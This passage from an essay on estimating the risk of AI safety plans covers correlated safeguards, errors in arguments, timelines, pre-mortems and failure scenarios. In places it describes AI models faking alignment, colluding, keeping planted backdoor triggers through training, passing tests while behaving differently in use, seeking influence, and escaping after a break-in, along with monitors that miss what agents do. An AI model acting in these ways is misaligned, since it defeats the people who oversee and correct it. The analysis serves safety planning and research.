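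He also agrees that 5% was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. For example, a developer might release a dangerous system by accident. But he doubts that such routes account for as much as half of the total risk. If they did, the total would be 10%. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a good reason to double Carlsmith's original estimate, or perhaps more than double it, but not to raise it anywhere near 77%.

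Carlsmith defends the method on the grounds that some outcomes do require many separate things to happen. For example, the probability that you win the lottery and are then struck by lightning while a shark eats you is tiny. Reducing an argument to one or two steps can hide how much must be true for it to hold.

The formula is a theorem of probability, so it can't be wrong. The objection holds when the plan could succeed without one of the listed steps, when the forecaster hasn't updated the later probabilities to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, or when they chose moderate figures out of caution. If every step is necessary and every figure is properly conditional, the product is correct, however small.

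In the example of easy and hard alignment, the eighth condition has a 90% chance of holding at the outset, but a 95% chance once the first seven have held, because seven successes are evidence that alignment is easy. A planner who assigns 90% to all eight conditions ignores this evidence.

The error also lowers the estimated chance of whichever outcome the steps lead to, so a plan can look too risky when the planner lists the steps to success and too safe when the list leads to catastrophe. Soares therefore recommends making both lists. A planner might put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 43% because it requires eight conditions that are each 90% likely. The same planner might think a catastrophe requires a developer to build a dangerous model, the tests to miss it and everyone to fail to stop it, each with a 50% chance, which would put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 87.5%. The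 two figures can't both be right, so the planner should look for steps that aren't necessary and probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier steps.

### Safeguards of which one must hold

Google's plan is to try to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals, and to limit the harm the model could do if the training fails. Here the planner multiplies the safeguards' chances of failure, because harm occurs only if they all fail.

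Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards with the same failure rate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. All ten would fail once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together, which is no better than having one safeguard.

Even a modest common cause removes most of the benefit. Let c be the chance of a fault that defeats all three safeguards, and q the chance that each one fails when that fault is absent. Then

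P(all three fail) = c + (1 − c) × q³

If c, the chance of a common cause that defeats all three safeguards, is 2%, the plan's chance of failure is at least 2%, twenty times the 0.1% for independent safeguards. To keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at 10%, q, its chance of failing without the common cause, must be about 8.2%, which gives a total of 2.05%. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 2.00%. Halving c, with each safeguard's overall failure rate still at 10%, would reduce it to about 1.07%.

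A planner can estimate how likely the second safeguard is to fail once the first has failed, instead of estimating c directly. In this example the chance is 27%, not 10%. Once two have failed, the third fails 77% of the time, because two failures are strong evidence that the common cause is present. Developers can measure this for safeguards that they attack in testing. For example, they can count how many of the attacks that got past a model's training also got past the monitor.

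A weak second safeguard can be more valuable than a strong one if it less often fails at the same time as the first. If the first safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but always when the first has also failed, leaves a 5% risk. Adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time leaves a 3% risk.

### Weaknesses that alignment methods share

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods to see whether they would fail for the same reasons. Two of them, already in use, train a model on ratings, either from people or from another AI that follows written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and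 predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

They compared these methods against seven possible causes of failure:

- The method costs so much that developers won't use it.
- AI capabilities jump suddenly or become extreme.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
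- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Counting the causes that Dung and Mai mark as definite for both members of a pair gives these overlaps:

| Pair of methods | Shared causes of failure, out of seven |
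|---|---|
| AI ratings and weak-to-strong training | 6 |
| Human ratings and AI ratings | 5 |
| Human ratings and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |
| Scientist AI and representation engineering | 0 |

The methods that take few extra resources and fit today's training process share the most ways of failing, so combining them gives much less protection than if they failed independently. Debate and representation engineering cover most of each other's weaknesses, but both could fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations, a risk for every method except Scientist AI. Scientist AI shares the fewest ways of failing with the others, but Dung and Mai expect it to produce much less capable systems for the foreseeable future, so commercial developers have little reason to choose it. Nobody yet knows whether it would combine well with current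 methods, and debate hasn't been tested in the most capable models.

These overlaps suggest where to look for common causes but don't give a value for c. Dung and Mai count a method as vulnerable if the cause gives it a non-negligible chance of failing, which could mean 5% or 95%, and the seven causes are not equally likely. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. Some of the ratings are also unsettled. In their summary table, they rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to pretended alignment or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

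Some experimental evidence suggests that different methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Training on human ratings, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training together failed to remove the trigger. But Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety testing, which work differently from training and may fail for different reasons. A plan that combines training with these outside controls could have less overlap in its failures than any plan built from training methods alone.

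### Errors in the argument

All these calculations depend on the planner having described the plan correctly. The formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg discussed earlier allows for the chance that the description is wrong. The planner's argument is either sound or flawed, so the formula multiplies the risk of catastrophe in each case by the probability of that case, then adds the two results.

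Suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk of severe harm at 1 in 1,000. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 10% if it were. The total risk is then 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 6 in 1,000.

More than four-fifths of this risk comes from a possible flaw in the argument. If the developer improved its safeguards until the stated risk was one in a million, but didn't make the argument more reliable, the total would fall only to 5 in 1,000. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it further, to about 3.5 in 1,000.

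To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues separate three kinds of error. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody knew about radioactive heating. The model that applies the theory may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Finally, the calculation may contain a slip. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate:

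P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

An AI safety case might assume that an AI system without certain abilities can't cause severe harm, and that a set of tests measures those abilities. If the first assumption has a 97% chance of being right, the second 98%, and the scoring of the tests 99.9%, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 5%.

Ord and colleagues collected error rates that help to judge such figures. Researchers estimated that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers deserve retraction, after adjusting for how closely different journals are read, and many flawed papers are not bad enough to retract. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. A 5% chance of a serious flaw is therefore not especially pessimistic, and may be too low for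 AI safety cases, given what reviewers found in DeepMind's.

Long arguments are particularly likely to contain errors. One safety analysis of a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a disaster from strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert the Earth into more of itself, was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw in the argument would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, and nobody would be around to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. Nobody published a correction until the collider had run for five years, though the corrected risk was even lower.

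A second, independent argument reduces the risk from a flawed argument. If a developer had two independent arguments for the 1 in 1,000 figure, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, there would be a 0.25% chance that both were flawed, and the total risk would fall from 6 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 1,000. But if both arguments relied on the same tests and had a 2% chance of sharing a flaw, the total risk would be about 3 in 1,000.

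Pessimists also have to allow for error, because doubt about an argument moves an extreme estimate towards the middle, whether the estimate is high or low. Suppose a critic argues that a plan has a 99% chance of failing, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the plan would fail half the time. The chance of failure is then 89%, and the chance of success rises from 1% to 11%.

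### A worst-case bound

The least certain number in this calculation is the risk if the argument is wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show how to avoid estimating it. An expert has a doubt x about the claim that a system fails no more than a share y of the times people call on it. In the worst case that fits this belief, the system fails exactly y of the time if the claim is true, and every time if the claim is false. The chance of failure is then at most

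y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the risk after a flaw set to 100%. With 5% doubt about a claim that the risk is 1 in 1,000, the upper bound is 5.1%, compared with 0.6% when the reviewer assumed a 10% risk after a flaw. The lower figure therefore depends mostly on the 10% assumption, which needs separate justification.

The bound can never be lower than the doubt, so it is very demanding. To be sure of a failure rate no worse than 1 in 1,000, an expert who claims a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% confident in that claim. Bishop and colleagues agree that this is too strict to be practical on its own.

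The worst-case failure rate quickly becomes more useful as the system passes tests, because a system that always failed would have failed the first one. This table gives that rate for an expert who starts with 90% or 99% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.05%.

| Tests passed without failure | 90% confident at the start | 99% confident at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
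| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The rate never falls below the original 0.05% unless the expert also thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults. That might be reasonable for a simple device, but hardly for a large AI model.

These results hold only if the tests resemble real use and the testers notice every failure. Both conditions may hold for a filter that blocks questions about weapons, because a developer can test it with thousands of realistic requests. They may not hold for deception, because a model that recognises tests could pass 1,000 of them and still behave differently in use. In that case, the planner's estimate should stay near the top row of the table.

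The British nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the early 1990s with software that would shut down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency. The plan required a failure rate no worse than 1 in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. Bishop and colleagues describe a revised safety case in which a second, simpler protection system, which used hardware instead of software, could support a stronger claim. The plant as a whole would then be safe enough if the software reached 1 in 1,000. Regulators accepted that figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence. AI developers who can't justify a strong claim about one safeguard could likewise rely on a second, provided that it really is different from the first.

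### Finishing before the deadline

The second condition for Google's plan was enough time to develop safeguards, which depends on two uncertain dates. One is when the work will finish, and the other is when AI reaches the capability that makes the work necessary. If the two dates are independent,

P(in time) = the sum, over all years, of P(work finishes that year) × P(capability has not arrived by the end of that year)

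Suppose a research programme has a 10% chance of finishing in its first year, 30% in each of the next two and 20% in the fourth. The remaining 10% is the chance that it finishes later or never, which counts as too late.

Forecasts of when the capability will arrive differ widely. In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers didn't slow down. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that his less demanding level of AI would arrive by 2070, which is about 2% a year if spread evenly. His forecast is from 2021, before today's AI agents, so it serves here only as an example of a slow forecast. The table assumes that each yearly chance stays the same.

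| Work finishes in | Chance | Capability not yet here, at one in three a year | Capability not yet here, at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 67% | 98% |
| Year 2 | 30% | 44% | 96% |
| Year 3 | 30% | 30% | 94% |
| Year 4 | 20% | 20% | 92% |
| **Chance of finishing in time** | | **33%** | **85%** |

Comparing only the median dates would hide much of this. On the fast forecast, the capability has a better-than-even chance of arriving by the end of the second year, and the work doesn't have a better-than-even chance of being finished until the third. The plan still has a one-in-three chance of success because both dates could easily be different.

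A planner who gives the two forecasts equal weight should average their results, which gives 59%. Averaging the yearly chances first would give about 54%, because it replaces two very different futures with one in between that neither forecaster expects.

Delay also lowers the chance of finishing in time much more on the fast forecast. If the work takes a year longer than planned, as research on the planning fallacy gives good reason to expect, the chance falls from 33% to 22% on the fast forecast and from 85% to 83% on the slow one. A one-year pause in AI development that let the safety work continue would raise the chance on the fast forecast from 33% to 49%.

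The two dates may not be independent. AI that speeds up its own development could also speed up safety research, so an early deadline might come with early results. In that case the table is too pessimistic. But some safety work can't start until the dangerous ability appears, because researchers need a model that has it. That work has to be finished after the ability appears and before somebody misuses or loses control of it.

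Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company has two to nine months for safety work, can serve as an example. Suppose that every length of time in that range is equally likely, and that the work has a 30% chance of taking three months, a 40% chance of taking six and a 30% chance of taking twelve. The time available has a 6/7 chance of exceeding three months, a 3/7 chance of exceeding six and no chance of reaching twelve. The chance of finishing in time is therefore 43% (0.3 × 6/7 + 0.4 × 3/7), and the chance of running out of time is 57%.

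### One figure for the whole plan

A planner can now combine the separate calculations into a single estimate. Suppose that a developer has an 85% chance of carrying out a research plan properly, and that the method then has a 70% chance of working. With the programme and forecasts above, the plan has a 20% chance of success on the fast forecast and a 51% chance on the slow one. If there is also a 20% chance that the planner's reasoning is unsound, and the plan would succeed only 10% of the time if it were, the chances of success fall to 18% and 42%. The chance of failure is therefore between 58% and 82%.

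The range is wide, but changing one input at a time shows what the planner should work on. Ignoring possible error in the reasoning, raising the method's chance of working from 70% to 80% adds three percentage points to the plan's chance of success on the fast forecast, and a one-year pause in AI development adds ten. On the slow forecast, the better method adds seven points and the pause adds one. A planner who expects the capability soon should therefore work on gaining time, while one who expects it later should work on improving the method, even if they agree about everything else.

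## Pre-mortems and the experiments that tested them

A pre-mortem is an exercise for finding dangers that a risk calculation has left out. Team members assume that their plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in a 2003 book and in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. It takes little time or effort, but researchers have tested it only a few times.

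### Klein's procedure

NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a guide for the US National Weather Service adapted from Klein's book, allows about an hour for the meeting:

1. Everyone gets to know the plan beforehand.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has been a complete and embarrassing failure. The ball doesn't show why.
3. Working alone, each person takes three minutes to write down every reason they can think of.
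4. Each person reads out one reason, and a facilitator writes it on a board. The team keeps going round the room until nobody has any reasons left.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting about the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to see whether any of the problems is starting to appear.

Collins's *The premortem* describes the version in Klein's article, in which people also write down problems they would normally be too polite to mention, and the project manager reads out the first reason. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide from EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, allows up to 20 minutes of silent writing so that the most talkative people don't steer everyone else. It also suggests inviting a "wild card", someone with broad experience and no direct connection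 to the project.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer's roadmap contains this goal: "By 30 June, an automated monitor will review every action that our AI agents take on company systems, and will block harmful ones." In January, the team responsible holds a pre-mortem. The leader asks everyone to imagine that it is July and the monitor has been a humiliating failure. The team settles on five reasons for the failure and changes the plan to deal with each.

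| Reason for the failure | Type of failure | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Managers moved the monitor's two engineers to a product launch in March | Implementation | Train two substitutes now, and let only the chief executive reassign the engineers |
| Busy teams switched the monitor off because it slowed their agents | Implementation | Try it with the busiest team in February, and remove other teams' ability to switch it off |
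| The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and missed the same harmful actions | Theory | Add simple rules that block the most dangerous actions, and test both safeguards with planted attacks |
| A new tool let agents act without going through the monitor | Theory | Block every new tool until an engineer has connected it to the monitor |
| Agents capable of serious damage arrived in April | Too late | Cover the most sensitive systems by the end of February and the rest by June |

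If the team accepts all five changes but keeps the same staff and date, the added work may make it less likely to finish on time. It needs to drop something, ask for more people or move the date for the less sensitive systems.

### Why assuming failure might help

At an ordinary meeting, someone who doubts a plan has to criticise colleagues' work to say so, and often stays silent. Klein demonstrated this at a workshop in 2022, according to McDermott (2023), who was there. He gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but kept quiet. In a pre-mortem, the leader has already declared the plan a failure, so a person who explains why is being helpful. According to the blog Farnam Street, Klein thinks members may even compete to raise obstacles that the others have missed.

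One of Klein's examples, which Collins retells, concerns software for planning military air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a team member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on field laptops. The developers had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, which contributed to the project's success. A success story from a method's inventor is weak evidence that the method usually works, but this one shows how a team can already have the knowledge it needs without anyone sharing it.

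Assuming failure may also help someone working alone. Klein argues in the NWS guide that people who ask what could go wrong still assume the plan will work, which restricts their thinking. When they treat failure as certain, they have to explain why it happened.

The evidence for this idea comes from an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. But as Collins points out, the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could all have been far-fetched.

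Klein's 2007 article misdescribes this result. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The error has spread widely. A management textbook from the City University of New York repeats it, and EFCOG tells nuclear contractors that the technique increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. A planner who believed this might think a pre-mortem had found nearly a third more real dangers.

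### Effects on confidence

In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins published the first direct test of the pre-mortem's effect on confidence that Collins describes. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Some students did a pre-mortem, while others listed the plan's pros and cons or only its cons. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much after a pre-mortem as after either kind of list. Students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose again, most in the pre-mortem group.

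That rise would be reasonable if the solutions were good and somebody was going to carry them out. In a real team it could come too early, because a fix that takes a minute to write down may take months to make. A team should reassess its confidence after it has made the changes.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports two smaller experiments in which students assessed a university's plan for getting everyone to change their passwords after a possible security breach. In the first, with 53 students, one group imagined that the plan had failed, another imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two. The effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations, but an estimate from so few people is imprecise.

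In the second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or with a group stage, and the researchers found no significant difference in confidence. This is some evidence that people can use the method by themselves. The experiment did little to test whether the method makes it more polite to voice doubts, because the students hadn't written the plan and had no colleagues who might take offense.

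### Better risks and fewer errors

A longer list is useful only if it contains real risks. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, tested this with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, whom they randomly assigned to teams of four to six. They trained each team in either the pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming, then gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to fit a torpedo with a proximity fuse, which goes off near its target.

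According to Collins, a panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as high-quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed better changes. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at finding those.

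The comparison with a real project makes this the best evidence that pre-mortems find true causes of failure and not just more causes. However, the experiment used a single historical case, and its sample is effectively about 20 teams because people in the same team don't provide independent results. Requiring creativity also leaves out dull risks, such as losing staff, which have stopped AI safety plans before. Gallop's dissertation on the experiment, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it didn't do better on every measure.

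Researchers at Michigan Technological University also measured how well people carried out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 Army cadets (52 by a later count) worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and took no longer overall.

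Each team tried both methods, so differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. But a field challenge is over quickly and teams can see their mistakes at once, while a team working on alignment might wait years to learn whether its plan was sound.

The pre-mortem's advantage is less clear when it is compared with another method that makes people think about failure. Researchers at the same university compared it with imagining a worst-case scenario. When 72 people assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of solutions and reasons the plan might fail. When 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. So much of its benefit over an ordinary review may come simply from spending time thinking about failure.

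### What teams do with the list

The largest record from working projects covers 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. EFCOG reports that teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 in each session of about three hours. Of the 425 risks that projects later listed in their formal risk registers, 313 (74%) had come from the pre-mortems. The rest came from later reviews that went through the project one activity at a time.

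These figures show that a pre-mortem produces a lot of material quickly, but they don't show that it beats other methods. The pre-mortem came first, so it was credited with every risk that both methods would have found. EFCOG also doesn't report how the projects turned out, so readers can't tell whether they went better than projects without a pre-mortem.

Most AI safety plans concern systems that nobody has built before. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, by Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, describes a pre-mortem on a similarly new system. Six designers were planning a device that libraries would lend to people with little computer experience. In an hour and a half, they listed 30 failures and 33 solutions, 15 of which were new to everyone on the team. For instance, they realised that they had dealt only with enthusiastic librarians, and that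 others might make the device sound difficult.

Bettin and colleagues warn that a pre-mortem can't guarantee a complete list of possible failures. They say it can add to more deliberate methods in high-hazard fields but not replace them. One such method is fault tree analysis, in which engineers break a system failure down into combinations of smaller faults. The same warning applies to AI safety.

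A long list also doesn't show which problem will prove fatal. Engineers had warnings about the seals that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. But *Hindsight bias*, an essay about judging past decisions, points out that to prevent the accident by heeding warnings, NASA would have had to act on every one that looked equally serious at the time. At Savannah River, team members could each place three sticky notes on the risks that worried them most. Voting makes the list manageable, though a team that underrates a danger will give it few votes.

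Teams may also avoid the most drastic remedy. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through a year-long project. On average, each team listed about 18 reasons for failure and 17 ways to prevent them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams made their games simpler. Daniel Kahneman had guessed that people who do a pre-mortem on a plan they are about to adopt will adjust it but not abandon it (quoted in Adam Smith, Esq., *The Premortem*, 2017).

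Kahneman saw this as an advantage, and for most business plans it probably is. But a safety team sometimes needs to reject a plan, and if pre-mortems nearly always end in small adjustments, the team needs a separate way to do that. According to ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, Klein has since added a "double-barreled" version that weighs the risks of a plan against the risks of doing nothing.

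### Blaming outside causes

The largest set of experiments is also the least favourable to pre-mortems. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing extra. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

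People who did the pre-mortem were less confident, especially compared with those who had imagined success. But they blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to act.

Unlike in Klein's procedure, people in these studies worked alone on personal predictions and goals, and no leader went through the reasons and assigned the work. Luck also decides many basketball games, so some of the blame placed on luck may have been accurate. The results don't refute the evidence from engineers and cadets, who worked in teams on problems they could influence. But they suggest that listing reasons won't change a plan unless somebody is responsible for acting on them.

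AI developers can easily find outside causes for a plan's failure. For example, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it pointed to competitors and governments. Those reasons may well be correct, and a pre-mortem in 2023 might have produced both. But the exercise would have helped only if Anthropic had then asked what it could do about them, such as making a narrower promise that didn't depend on competitors. A team can do this for its whole list by writing beside each outside cause one thing it will do differently.

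### Why lower confidence isn't better calibration

Lowering a forecast makes it more accurate if it was too high, but less accurate if it was about right. Suppose a pre-mortem lowers every forecast by 20 percentage points. The table below shows how this would affect the students' forecasts for their school projects and Open Philanthropy's much better calibrated forecasts of between 60% and 80%.

If everyone in a group states the probability q, and a share p of the events happen, the group's Brier score is

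p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

where a lower score is better.

| Group | Stated probability | Share that happened | Score before | Score after losing 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 74% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Grant staff | about 70% | 67% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The students' forecasts would improve a good deal, though they would still be overconfident. The staff's forecasts would become no better than answering 50% every time.

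To improve calibration generally, a pre-mortem would have to lower confidence more for bad plans than for good ones. The experiments by Veinott and colleagues and by Keysor and colleagues each used a single plan, so neither could show this. In the password experiment, students read the same plan but ended with different levels of confidence depending on what they had imagined. Those who imagined failure may have noticed real flaws, or picturing failure may just have made it seem more likely.

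Until somebody settles this, a planner should use the pre-mortem to improve the plan, not to estimate its chance of failure. The results of similar past plans are a better starting point for that estimate, and the planner can write down a forecast based on them before the exercise begins. The planner can then revise the forecast if the pre-mortem reveals a specific fault, such as a monitor that shares the weaknesses of the agents it watches, but not because the meeting left people feeling gloomy.

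### Pre-mortems of AI safety plans

No AI developer appears to have published a pre-mortem of its own safety plan. Developers publish limitations and threat models, and other writers have produced long accounts of how AI could go wrong, but none of these shows a team assuming that its own plan had failed and then changing the plan. Companies may well hold pre-mortems in private, but unless they publish the failures they predicted and what later happened, outsiders can't learn how many of the real failures they foresaw.

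Some people in AI safety use a variant called Murphyjitsu, named after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches it mainly for personal plans. The planner imagines hearing some months later that the plan failed, and asks how surprising the news would be. If it wouldn't be very surprising, the planner works out the most likely cause, changes the plan to prevent it, and repeats the exercise until failure would come as a shock.

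An advantage of Murphyjitsu is that every imagined cause of failure leads straight to a change in the plan. Its weakness is that planners stop once failure would surprise them. Overconfident planners, like the thesis students who missed even their worst-case dates, may be surprised by common failures. An outsider who knows how similar plans turned out could better judge when to stop. There appear to be no published data on whether people who use Murphyjitsu achieve more of their goals or forecast them more accurately.

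### What a good trial would measure

A good trial would randomly assign teams with real plans to hold either a pre-mortem or an ordinary review of the same length. A third group could look up how similar projects had turned out, because the easiest alternative might work just as well. Each team would estimate its chance of success before the exercise, right after it, and again after changing the plan. Once the deadlines had passed, people who didn't know which method each team had used would judge whether the team had met its goal.

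Researchers could then compare the groups' success rates and Brier scores. They should also count how many of the actual causes of failure each team had listed, and how many of the listed problems the team had acted on. If a method predicted the causes but didn't change the success rate, researchers should improve its final step rather than lengthen the list.

If pre-mortems raised the share of goals met from 50% to 65%, such a trial would need about 170 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No AI developer has that many comparable safety goals, so several developers would have to pool theirs, or researchers would have to study ordinary software security projects instead.

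A smaller experiment could test calibration without waiting to see how a plan turns out. Researchers would take a safety plan, make a second version with serious faults planted in it, and give each team one version. If pre-mortems work as intended, teams should find more of the planted faults than in an ordinary review, and their confidence should fall much further for the faulty plan than for the sound one. If confidence fell equally for both, the exercise would only be making people more pessimistic.

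## Written failure scenarios and exercises

A pre-mortem usually leaves a team with a list of causes. A failure scenario is a written, step-by-step account of how a plan could go wrong, so its writer also has to decide what happens first, who knows about it, who can act, and what each safeguard does. In the invented example of the AI monitor, the team listed the loss of two engineers and the early arrival of dangerous agents as separate problems. In a scenario, managers move the engineers in March, the agents arrive in April, and somebody has to decide whether to hold the agents back until the monitor works. Nobody had the authority to make that decision, which the team couldn't have learned from the list.

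*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, found a problem of this kind in its own policy proposals. The group wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI that outperformed the best human programmers. When it wrote out the events in order, it realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. It then added a crash programme to develop that technology to an earlier part of the story.

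The group suggests asking at every step what happens next and whether anybody would gain by acting differently. This method can be used to test a proposal to make AI developers legally liable for harm. Suppose an American company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may be misaligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it doesn't help the company decide whether to use this AI. The scenario reveals this gap in the proposal, which could still be worthwhile against misuse.

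One reader of the group's post objected that governments often act on pride or whim rather than self-interest. A planner can allow for this by including in a scenario at least one bad decision that nobody had a good reason to make.

### A story of failure

Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two ways of losing control of AI, neither of which begins with a malicious machine surprising its makers. In one, people use AI to pursue measurable goals. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. Institutions keep improving by their own measures while drifting away from what people want, and people slowly lose the ability to correct them.

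In the other, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, because seeking influence helps them score well. They behave well as long as that is useful. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock weakens the usual controls, a few systems fail, and their failures set off others until people can't recover.

The essay gives no dates, so nobody can grade it as a forecast, but a planner can use it to look for safeguards that might not act in time. Christiano suggests that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one, so they may not respond strongly until it is too late. A developer that expects a warning before any disaster should ask whether its repairs could hide that warning. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against his worry, because it was serious enough to make OpenAI pause training, but the company's repairs did not prevent another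 escape.

Holden Karnofsky wrote similar stories on his blog, Cold Takes, and described them as more about "visualizing possibilities than about providing arguments". It is sensible not to treat such stories as strong evidence.

### A forecast with dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. Its summary calls it a "best guess" based on trends, wargames and expert feedback. In the story, AI takes over the work of building better AI in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. In one ending, the race with China continues and people lose control, and in the other, they slow down.

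Many details in *AI 2027* are specific enough to check. In the story, an invented company, OpenBrain, builds data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ calculations, a thousand times as many as GPT-4 needed. When the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 its estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026).

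A planner can use such a measurement to adjust a deadline. The story reaches superintelligence about 32 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, superintelligence would arrive after 49 months, in May 2029. At 70–90%, it would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. These dates assume a constant pace, which is doubtful because AI speeds up its own development in the story. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, and a single figure can hide large differences between kinds of prediction.

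Mostly accurate predictions in the scenario's early chapters are only weak evidence for its ending, because a forecaster who expected superintelligence to be easy to align could have made the same predictions for 2025.

The title also misled people about how confident the team was. According to Hamamoto, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median date when the team began writing. By the time it finished, his median for human-level AI was 2028 and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. A reader who took the story as the team's shared forecast would have planned for a date earlier than any member's median.

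### A plan played forward

In July 2026 the group published a story about a plan it recommends. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The main events are:

- **2029:** The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners declare their AI chips, inspectors visit data centres, and all new training stops.
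- **2030:** Training resumes. Companies must publish how they train their models, and many companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- **2035:** Governments stop making AI more capable once it matches the best human experts in every field. Those AI systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.
- **2040:** Governments judge the systems trustworthy, hand over much of their power to them, and allow a careful move to superintelligence.

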